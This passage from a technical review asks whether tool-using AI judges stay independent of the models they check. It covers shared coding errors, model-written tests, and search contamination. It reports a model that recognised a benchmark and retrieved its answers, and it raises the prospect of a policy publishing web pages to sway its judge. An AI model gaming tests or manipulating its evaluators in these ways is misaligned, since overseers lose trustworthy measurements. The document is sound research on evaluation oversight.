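On simple coding tasks, adding the tools lowered scores by up to nine percentage points. Judges based on GPT-4 models already chose correctly more than 97% of the time, so the tools could introduce far more errors than they could fix. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code added noise.

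They also inspected 30 failures on general chat and safety tasks, which they had not designed the tools for. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. In nine, including six of those 18, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. For instance, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one, when it should have picked the refusal. Because the sample contained only failures, we can't use it to estimate how many errors the tools corrected, and the proportions could differ for code or long factual answers.

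When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the three steps, its scores did not improve notably on any of four datasets. With one prompt, it often failed to give a verdict in the required format. The steps may have helped by making the model test particular claims. *VeriHarness* (2026) similarly argues that a model can catch its own errors with the same tools it had when it made them because, as a checker, it directs those tools at one specific claim.

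### Training a judge to write and run code

Another approach is to train the judge to use its tools. An early attempt was Themis, a reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training). Li and colleagues modified its architecture so it could call tools, including a search engine and a code interpreter. When Findeis and colleagues tried Themis on their own data, it chose correctly in 48.0% to 49.5% of pairs, no better than guessing. They caution that their setup may have been at fault, and that Themis's code tool needs ready-made tests, which their data lacked. However, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also reports scores of only 50% to 52% for Themis on three standard benchmarks.

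Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with TIR-Judge. They started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The judge reasons in text, writes a Python program, reads the output, and can repeat this before giving its verdict. The training data contained about 26,000 comparisons covering mathematics, code, instructions that a program can check, general conversation and safety. The reward was

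reward = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

Here "correct" is 1 if the verdict matches the known label and 0 otherwise. "Clean" is 1 if the judge follows the required format, its programs run without errors, and it makes no more than three tool calls. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, and a correct verdict with a failed program gets 0.1. On conversation and safety tasks, the judge gets the full reward only if it uses no tool. Training therefore also influences whether the judge runs a tool at all, which is the first decision in the system of Findeis and colleagues.

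In one example, a user asks for a letter written entirely in capitals and containing the letter O at least 40 times. The original Qwen3-8B, reasoning in text, counted 23 and 20 Os in the two responses and chose the wrong one. The trained judge wrote a program that counted 58 and 60 and found lower-case letters in the second response, so it chose the first. The base model's poor counting no longer affected the verdict, although the judge still had to identify what to count.

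The next table shows how often three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge picked the better of two answers. The trained version is the one Xu and colleagues trained without examples from a stronger model.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can check | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Programming | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
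| General knowledge and reasoning | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |

Access to code barely changed the average score until Xu and colleagues trained the judge to use it. Most of the improvement came on tasks that a program can settle, such as counting letters. This is what one would expect if coverage limits what a tool can add, since a program can't supply a missing fact about chemistry. The smaller judge fits this pattern less well, because its score on the science questions rose from 35.0% to 61.7%. It began well below chance, so training probably fixed other faults as well.

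Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution disabled, to separate the effect of the tool from that of training. The judge with code execution was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly worse on conversation and safety.

You et al. compared TIR-Judge with judges trained to reason only in text. On one benchmark it scored 83.7%, ten points above the best text-only judge. On another it scored 66.7%, slightly below two text-only judges at 67.0% and 67.7%. You et al. found no uniform advantage for judges that use tools or other active checks, and note that these benchmarks do not isolate what the tools contribute.

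### Higher accuracy and shared errors

Xu and colleagues also had TIR-Judge choose among several answers written by a policy. On difficult programming and mathematics problems, its choices were correct 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points more often than those of a text-only judge. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly tested a judge they trained to check solutions with Python. It chose from 128 attempts at each problem and picked a correct solution for 79.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 72.4% for a Qwen3 model of the same size that reasoned only in text.

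These figures are useful to a developer who wants better answers, but they don't show whether the judge is more lenient toward errors typical of its own base model. TIR-Judge's training data included answers from Qwen3-8B, the base model of the 8-billion-parameter judge, as well as from a larger Qwen model and two Gemma models. This may have taught the judge to catch some of its base model's errors, but the reported scores can't confirm it because they don't separate the judge's mistakes by the model that wrote the answer.

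Tools can make a judge more accurate while concentrating its remaining errors on answers from its own base model. Suppose that, without tools, a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 wrong answers from its own base model and 400 of 1,000 comparable wrong answers from another model. With a code interpreter, it catches arithmetic errors in 300 of the answers it had accepted from each model, so it now accepts 300 and 100. It accepts far fewer wrong answers overall, but it now accepts its own model's three times as often as the other model's, up from 1.5 times.

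Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this leniency in *Verification Mirage*. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was in general and how easily each model's errors passed. All six judges still favoured their own errors, with odds of accepting them 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half of the comparable errors from other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

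The models in that experiment had no external tools. When Jin and colleagues asked them to solve the problems again without seeing the wrong answers, the models gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. So answering independently can fail when the same model has to read the same image twice, even though it worked well in Zhou's mathematics experiment.

Among studies of judges with tools, *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring shared error. In the study, GPT-5.4 checked written commentary on chess moves. The system splits the commentary into separate claims, and the judge tests each one with more than 15 tools, including Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Of 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as false, GPT-5.4 missed 14 (48%) without tools and 6 (21%) with them.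 The tools exposed errors, but the sample drew on commentary from several models, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 remained lenient toward its own errors.

Hebbar and colleagues then gave the same commentary to a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had the tools. The table shows the share of checkable claims that each judge marked false.

| Model that wrote the commentary | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
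|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% |

Each judge found fewer errors in its own model's commentary than the other judge did, while the two nearly agreed about DeepSeek's. The three writers ranked in the same order under both judges, so any leniency did not change which model looked best. But the difference in error counts is what one would expect if tools did not make the judges fully independent of the models they evaluated.

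Misread evidence accounts for part of the difference. GPT-5.4 rejected several valid claims by Gemini, including one that White could not prevent a certain knight move. The tools showed that the move was still legal after White's replies, which supported the claim, but GPT-5.4 treated this as a refutation. A judge can also read the evidence correctly and still defer to a false expert note, as in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026). In the chess study, the tools returned correct information both when GPT-5.4 rejected valid claims and when it accepted false ones that Gemini caught. Hebbar and colleagues did not also compare the judges without tools, so their results can't show whether the tools narrowed or widened the gap.

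## Tests written by the model whose code they check

Running code helped judges most on competition problems, which specify the output a program must produce. In everyday programming, someone has to write the tests, often the model that wrote the code. Running the tests shows accurately whether the code produces the expected output, but the same model may have decided what output to expect.

### Separately written programs that fail together

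Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the output. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Across a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the assumption were true.

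*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. Five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages were combined into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests to enter the main experiment, and 48 did.

From each program's own failure rate, they calculated how often two or more programs would fail on the same input by chance:

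P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

This predicts 115 joint failures in a million inputs. Ron and colleagues observed 429, which is 29.2 standard deviations above the prediction. Varying the agent or the language did not remove the overlap. In 121 pairs of programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs, different agents wrote the two programs.

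Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Three of the program's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the mistake appeared in two of them. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. Suppose two points are 2 units apart and the third lies 0.1 above the midpoint between them. A circle of radius 1 contains all three, while the circle through them has a radius of about 5. If the given radius is 2, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

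Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but a clearer specification might not have prevented this one. A model that used the wrong circle in its code would probably use it again to work out a test's expected result.

Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. If the failures had been independent, the average would have fallen below one. The average of 131 could be explained by 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Voting removes a fault only when no more than one member of a group has it. Of the 17,296 groups, 5,406 contain at least two of the 18 programs, which would give an average of 5,406 / 17,296 × 419 = 131 failures.

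The experiment covers a single specification, with one program per configuration, so the exact figures could differ elsewhere.

### How a misreading passes its own test

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how code and tests can agree and both be wrong. The model writes both from one interpretation of the specification, so if that interpretation is mistaken, the tests check for the same wrong behavior that the code implements.

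Suppose a shop charges $5 for delivery, but its written requirement makes delivery free for orders of at least $50 after discounts. A model overlooks the words "after discounts" and writes code that compares the full price with $50. It then writes three tests for that code.

| Full price | Discount | Price after discount | Correct fee | Fee the program charges | Expected fee in the model's test |
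|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | None | $40 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 | 10% | $90 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $60 | 20% | $48 | $5 | $0 | $0 |

The program passes all three tests. The third uses an order that triggers the fault, but the model worked out the expected fee from the same misreading. Someone who had read the requirement correctly would have expected a $5 fee, and the test would have failed. That person would still have missed the fault if they had tried only the first two orders, so a test writer needs suitable inputs as well as a correct reading.

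Having the same model write the tests in a fresh conversation helps with errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but much less with errors the model makes consistently. If the model misreads a requirement in one attempt out of five, it will usually read it correctly on a second attempt, but if it misreads the requirement nine times out of ten, the new tests will usually repeat the error.

### Tests written after faulty code

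Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much the code already in a conversation affects the tests a model then writes. Five models wrote Python programs for three public sets of tasks. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty program whose fault was hardest to expose. Models then wrote tests either in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as their own earlier reply, or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

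Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models showed the difference.

The expected outputs are the most likely cause of the gap. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the programs' lines, and the number of tests did not explain the difference. In many cases, tests written from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code in view, yet they detected more faults. The tests written with the code in view apparently reached the fault but had its incorrect result as their expected output. However, Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected outputs directly.

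When a model already had the code, adding the task description raised its tests' fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points. Asking the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step or verify its own tests left detection 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description.

The same models wrote the tests in both conditions, so the gain came from hiding the code and not from using a different model. Even with the code hidden, the tests missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had selected faults that were hard to find, and the experiment does not separate faults the models misunderstood from faults no test happened to trigger.

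### When a capable writer matters more than a separate one

Two other studies found no advantage in having a different model write the tests. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them, five times each. They measured what share of 46 deliberately inserted faults each set of tests detected. Sonnet's own tests detected 85.1%. Tests written by a second copy of Sonnet in a fresh conversation detected 95.4%, while those written by GPT-5.5 in the same role detected 85.1%.

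Sonnet's tests mostly missed behavior that it had implemented correctly. In one service, a key prevented a repeated payment request from charging the user twice. Sonnet correctly tied the key to the user, but its tests didn't check for the mistake of tying it to a single login session. The second copy caught this kind of fault in some runs. Unlike the first, it received altered versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch, and could add tests for them.

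This is good evidence for having the same model take a second look, but weak evidence about shared blind spots, because Sonnet's programs were correct in all 15 runs and none of the faults in the comparison were its own. The comparison between Sonnet and GPT-5.5 also covers only one pair of models, and the difference may simply reflect ability.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used errors that the models made themselves. When a programming language or database changes, an old program may keep running but return different results. The researchers had four models repair programs after documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite, mostly by choosing among prepared code fragments. Each model also wrote test inputs from the release notes, so the researchers could check every model's repairs with every model's tests.

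The table shows the share of wrong repairs that passed on the 21 tasks for which each of the four models wrote at least one valid test.

| Model that wrote the tests | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | Qwen3.6's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 16% | 13% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20% | 26% | 27% | 2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 40% | 16% | 21% | 23% |

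On average, a model's tests passed 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models' wrong repairs. If models were worse at catching their own errors than other models' errors, the first figure should be higher. GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the four, generally wrote the best tests. Another set of inputs it wrote in a separate run passed at most 3% of any model's wrong repairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test writer's ability matters more than whether it is a separate model, and advise developers to choose the strongest available test writer over a weaker second model.

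The advice is reasonable, but the averages depend heavily on GPT-5.6-luna, whose tests caught all its own wrong repairs. Among the other three models, a model's own tests passed 21.5% of its wrong repairs, while the other two models' tests passed 15.6%. For gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6, the model's own tests were the worst of the four sets. GPT-5.6-luna also wrote two sets of inputs from the same prompt, and their results differed by up to 13 percentage points, so the 2.6-point difference between the averages is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues made this comparison after seeing their main results, and they call it a hypothesis for further testing.

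The models in this comparison also wrote only the inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the language or database. In the delivery example, the equivalent would be a trusted older program that charges $5 for the third order. A model could still overlook that order, but its misreading could no longer determine the expected fee.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had three of the models write both whole programs and the expected outputs for testing them. The models' own tests rejected 65% of the correct programs by gpt-oss-20b, 49% of those by Qwen3.6 and 13% of those by GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model. But 15 of GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs passed both its own tests and a check on typical inputs.

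### Do stronger models fail more alike?

If a second model writes the tests or a rival program, its usefulness as a check depends on how much its failures overlap with the first model's. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests more often than expected by chance, but the overlap was smaller for stronger models. This appears to conflict with Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, who reported that models' errors in question answering become more alike as the models improve.

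The studies measured different kinds of similarity. The question-answering studies compared the answers themselves, for instance by counting how often two models chose the same wrong option. Nogueira and colleagues recorded only which tests each program failed. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, the number that both would fail by chance is

expected shared failures = FᵢFⱼ / T

With ten tests and two failures each, that is 0.4. The researchers then measured how far the actual overlap exceeded this value.

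If the correct output is 7 and two programs print 6 and 9, Nogueira and colleagues would count a shared failure, while a study that compares answers would count two different mistakes. Programs with the same fault can also fail on different tests. When the researchers inspected the code by hand, they found that different patterns of failure often had a common cause. Stronger models may therefore fail on less similar sets of tests while still making similar mistakes.

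The selection of cases also differs, so both sets of findings can be correct. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that were very easy or very hard for an earlier group of models, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

Programs from the same model tended to fail on the same tests, even when the model was strong. This result matters more than the one above when the judge and policy are made from one base model. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt made almost no difference.

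### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests written from the specification alone avoid copying errors from the code, but they can still be wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) examined this using requests from the histories of real software projects. Four models wrote test suites without seeing any implementation. The researchers then ran the suites on a correct program written by human developers and on incorrect programs for the same request.

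| Model that wrote the suite | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

GLM-5.2's suites failed the correct program 58% of the time, so its high score in the last column is not enough to show that its tests are good. A suite that failed every program would catch every error but be useless. GPT-5.6's suites failed the correct program more often (70%) than the wrong ones (51%), and so did Fable 5's (44% and 13%). The figures for wrong programs come from only 7 to 20 repositories per model, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The low pass rates for the correct program come from more data.

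Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether models favour their own errors when they can run code. Ten models reviewed finished programs without knowing which model wrote them, and could write and run tests before deciding whether to accept them. Each wrong program had a correct counterpart by the same model. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% and 75%, respectively. Two more reviewers showed differences of four or five points, and the other four showed no clear difference.

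These judges had access to an interpreter and ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews. Running tests evidently did not make the GPT models or Opus 5.5 independent of their own errors. But the GPT reviewers also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct programs, compared with 45% to 61% of other models' correct programs. They were therefore lenient toward their own code whether it was right or wrong. A reviewer's tests failed the wrong program and passed its correct counterpart in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

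### Measuring independence for each pair

Engineering standards have long required someone other than the developer to check critical software. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software and systems, defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms. DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, bases the amount of verification, and how independent it must be, on how critical the software is.

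Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that such rules are no longer sufficient. Two organisations can have separate staff, management and budgets and still use the same language model, or models with much of their training data in common. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a particular pair, here the model that writes the code and whatever checks it. He proposes to measure it with a ratio:

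ρ = share of the builder's own faults that the checker misses / share of independently inserted faults that it misses

A value of 1 means the checker is independent, and a higher value means it is more likely to miss the builder's faults than other faults. If other models' errors stand in for inserted faults, Cuadron and Gupta's results give about 1.2 for Opus 5.5 reviewing its own programs and more than 1.5 for each GPT reviewer. Sion and April's experiment gives only the denominator, because Sonnet made no errors of its own. For the ratio to measure independence, the two sets of faults must also be equally hard to find.

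A checker can have a ratio near 1 and still accept most wrong programs. GLM-5.3 accepted 98% of its own wrong programs and 94% of other models', a ratio of 1.04, so it was almost independent by this measure. A developer needs the miss rate as well as the ratio. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes.

Some checks don't depend on a language model's judgement. A type checker finds operations on the wrong kind of data, a sanitizer detects invalid use of memory, and a proof checker confirms that a program satisfies a formal statement. Ghanem prefers such tools wherever they exist, because they provide independence for the faults they cover. But they cover only some faults. In the delivery example, a type checker could confirm that the fee is a number and random testing could check for crashes, but neither would detect that the third customer should have paid $5.

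A formal proof could detect the error if the formal rule included the discount. If a model left the discount out when translating the requirement, the proof would certify the wrong fee. If the shop's requirement had never mentioned discounts, no tool could determine which price should count, and the shop would have to decide.

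## A judge that searches the same web as the policy

Web search can give a judge the same evidence the policy used, because the policy can search too. If the policy took a false claim from a web page and the judge's search returns the same page, that page is not independent confirmation of the claim. Search still seems to avoid the problem with self-written tests, because somebody other than the model wrote most of the pages, and it helped the judges that Findeis and colleagues tested on long factual answers.

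### One claim from query to verdict

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied HerO, a fact-checking system that searches a fixed store of text instead of the live web. They ran every step with a small version of Llama 3.1. The model writes imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim, and the system looks for sentences in the store that resemble them. The model then writes a question that each retrieved sentence answers, and bases its verdict on these questions and answers. Bakke and Heggelund compared the original prompt with prompts that asked for articles supporting the claim, refuting it, or presenting both sides.

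One claim in the data was that a US congressman had been part of a company that had to pay $75 million over hospice fraud. The correct verdict is "refuted". The congressman's father helped found the company and sold it in 2004, nine years before the government sued it.

| Step | What happened with this claim | How policy and judge could coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | When the prompt asked for support, the model's articles named several companies, none of them the right one. When it asked for a refutation, they called the claim unfounded. | Models from one base may expect the same story and search for it. |
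| Ranking | Two sentences appeared among the top four under all four prompts. | A search engine may put the same pages first for different queries. |
| Reading | One of these sentences gave only a surname and meant the father. The model wrote a question about the son's company. | Both may misread the same sentence. |
| Verdict | The four prompts led to three different verdicts. | Both may give the same evidence the same weight. |

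The model reached the correct verdict both when prompted for a refutation and when prompted for both sides, but in the second case its reasoning was bad. It concluded that the owners had sold the company before the fraud started, although its own evidence showed that the father still worked there at the time of the alleged fraud.

Over all 500 claims, the prompts changed much of what the system retrieved but had much less effect on its verdicts. Only 42% to 56% of the documents retrieved by either of two versions were retrieved by both. The prompt for supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4%, and the other two prompts changed no category's share by more than 0.8 percentage points.

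Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the model may pick out the key evidence, or the different documents may have had similar content. The totals could also hide changes that cancel out, if some claims moved from "supported" to "refuted" while others moved the opposite way. If the result holds for larger models, a slanted query won't necessarily produce a slanted verdict. But making the judge search differently from the policy may then do little to make its verdicts independent.

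Some of the slant came from the model's safety training. When the prompt asked for supporting articles, the model refused at least once on 94 of the 500 claims, including a claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Under each of the other prompts, it refused on five claims or fewer. A policy and a judge built on this model might both search mainly for evidence against such claims, whether or not they were false.

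### What a collection supports and what a search opens

A search agent opens only some of the documents it could read, and the first ones influence where it looks next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, therefore distinguish the conclusion that a whole collection supports from the one that an agent's reading supports. They give each document a score Y from −1 to 1, depending on which side of a question it supports and how strongly. The collection's position is the average over all N documents:

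θ* = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

Suppose a collection contains ten equally strong studies of a drug, of which four found that it works and six found that it doesn't. If we score each favourable study +1 and each unfavourable study −1, the collection averages −0.2, but an agent that opens three favourable studies and one unfavourable study gets an average of 0.5. If the search engine lists the favourable studies first, the policy and the judge may both open them and agree that the drug works, even though they cite each study accurately.

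Xiao and colleagues tested how much the order of results matters by listing either supporting or opposing documents first. They used a publicly available research agent and 36 questions. After two documents, the average stance of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, that average fell in a different category (supporting, opposing or neutral) from the average for the whole collection.

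The order also affected later searches. Each pair of runs began with the same query and the same random draws, but by the fourth round 64% of the pairs were using different queries and 75% had opened a different sequence of documents. A policy and a judge that start with the same question may therefore read different documents. This does not necessarily make their reading more representative, since both may still see a one-sided part of the collection.

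To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues predict a score for every document in advance, then adjust the average using the documents the agent opened, giving extra weight to those it was unlikely to choose. This reduced the average error from 0.573 to 0.229. However, the predictions alone, which ignore the agent's search, had an error of 0.240, so nearly all the improvement came from considering the whole collection. The adjustment also requires knowing the probability that the agent would open each document, which a developer using an ordinary search engine would not normally know.

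Xiao and colleagues prove that if a method recovers the collection's average no matter what the agent reads, its results for two different searches will agree on average. So if a developer applied this correction to both the policy's search and the judge's search, agreement between the results wouldn't show whether the searches were independent or how much the policy and judge had read in common.

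### When both read the same false result

The documents themselves may be wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often agents accept false information from a tool. They tested 14 models with three tools, changing only the part of each result that mattered for the answer:

- For web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions. The researchers had a language model rewrite the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
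- For sub-agents, the agents summarised documents by asking another language model for a summary of each. The researchers replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one.
- For code, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running programs. The researchers multiplied or divided the printed numbers by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contained the false information. The override rate is the adoption rate on only the items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

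| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a search result is often reasonable, since people search for what they don't know. The override rates are more worrying because the models had the right answer and gave it up. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results.

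Adoption rates varied by model, from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4-nano for search, and from 5% to 60% for code. Agents adopted the inserted answer 12.6% of the time even when it answered an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. On a subset of the search questions, four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted the plausible false answer about half the time and had override rates between 33% and 40%.

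The agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the search and code runs in which they adopted false information. Yet two Qwen models whose full reasoning was available noted a conflict in 88% and 96% of such code runs, and usually mentioned the correct number. A judge could likewise question a result in its reasoning and still base its verdict on that result.

These search results were more uniformly wrong than the web usually is. The researchers removed the correct answer wherever they detected it, so an agent that searched again would find the same false answer. This may explain why asking the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls helped only a little with search. Across six models, this instruction lowered average adoption of wrong results from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, from 39.0% to 35.2% for sub-agents and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. It barely affected accuracy when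 the tools returned correct results. Asking the models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced adoption further, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy on correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

A judge would face the same difficulty with a real error that many sites have copied. Suppose the policy and the judge both see the same false result, and each adopts it 68% of the time. If they do so independently, both will adopt it in about 46% of cases (0.68 × 0.68). If one tends to adopt what the other does, as two models from the same base might, the share could be as high as 68%. At the frontier models' rate of about half, both would adopt it in about 25% of cases if they did so independently.

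Even the 46% figure involves a strong dependence, because both models depend on the same page. Suppose that search returns a false result for a share q of claims, that each model adopts it with probability a, and that the models make no other errors. The share of claims on which both are wrong is then

q × a² = 0.10 × 0.68² = 4.6%

when q is 10%. Each model is wrong on 6.8% of all claims, so fully independent errors would coincide on only 0.068², or 0.46%, of them. The shared page makes joint errors ten times as common. In general the factor is 1/q, so it grows as false results become rarer. The judge approves 68% of the policy's errors, although it would be wrong on only 6.8% of claims chosen at random.

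These calculations are only an illustration, because Yang and colleagues tested agents answering questions, not judges assessing another model's answers. A judge that has seen the policy's claim might accept a matching search result more readily, or it might be more sceptical if it is instructed to look for mistakes.

### Answers and traces on the live web

Search can also spoil the tests developers use to measure a judge's accuracy. Many public benchmarks have their questions and answers online, where a search agent can find them. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, agents found a benchmark's labelled answers for about 3% of questions, and their accuracy on those questions fell after the researchers blocked the site hosting the data.

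*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in six sets of medical questions. The agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set. When it found a leaked answer, its accuracy was generally above 95%, however hard the set. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another older set. Leaks raised overall scores by only 4% at most, partly because the agents could already answer many of these questions.

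A judge could use such pages to look up the answers to the hidden check, then approve correct answers and reject wrong ones. It would look accurate and independent of the policy, but it would have no answer key when it later evaluated new advice.

Newer benchmarks can leak too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 problems that require finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic disclosed in a March 2026 correction that a team of agents had reached answers to 11 problems in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, an improved check found three cases that an earlier check had missed.

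The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports rates of 0.87% for the team and 0.24% for the single agent. These match 11 and 3 out of 1,266, but they may not be directly comparable, because the single agent's three cases exclude any that the earlier check had caught. According to The Decoder, in two problems the model concluded that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained the benchmark's answers. Anthropic did not classify this as a safety problem, because it had not restricted the search.

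The rates are small, but in both problems the model looked for the benchmark only after long, unsuccessful searches for the answer. If that is typical, leaks would most affect the hardest problems, where a judge is also most likely to need outside evidence.

The agents' own searches also left traces on the web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a forum post about Anthropic's account, explains that some commercial sites turn each search query into a lasting public page. These pages can reveal earlier agents' guesses or how those agents divided up a problem, even if they don't contain an answer. Later agents can find the pages, and one correctly identified them as traces of other agents' searches. The post compares this to ants following other ants' scent trails. It doesn't establish that the traces changed any agent's answer.

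The web may change between the policy's advice and the judge's verdict. Suppose the policy, while researching televisions, searches a shop's site for a particular model with "8K resolution", and the site creates a page with that title. The judge later searches for the same model and finds the page. If it takes the title as a product description, it mistakes the policy's guess for independent confirmation. This can happen without anyone intending it. A policy that could publish its own pages could influence the judge more directly, and training on the judge's verdicts might reward it for doing so.

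### What frozen or separate collections would fix

A developer could close this channel by saving a copy of the relevant pages before the policy starts work and letting the judge search only that copy. Nothing the policy did afterwards could then reach the judge through the web. The developer could also remove known answer keys from the copy and repeat a search exactly to find out why a verdict went wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated search environments like this, private test questions, and search logs that auditors can inspect.

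But freezing the collection preserves its errors and creates new ones as facts change. Some of the false answers that agents adopted in the experiments by Yang and colleagues had once been true, and an old copy would supply answers of this kind. A judge with last year's prices could reject good advice about which television is cheapest, or approve outdated advice.

A fixed collection also leaves the judge's search habits unchanged. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small fixed collections of documents about fictional people and events. When the first page of results listed a document supporting the wrong answer before one supporting the right answer, nine models gave the wrong answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often than when the order was reversed. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt instead, nine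 models showed no clear effect of order. But the models then no longer had to spend a limited number of steps searching and opening documents, which may explain some of the difference.

In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. A judge is in a similar position when it receives the policy's answer before it searches. The suggestion had no clear effect on three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5), but it lowered the accuracy of six other models. For these six, the table shows the drop, in percentage points, in how often they answered correctly and in how often they found or opened at least one document that contradicted the suggestion.

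| Model | Correct answers | Found contrary evidence | Opened contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
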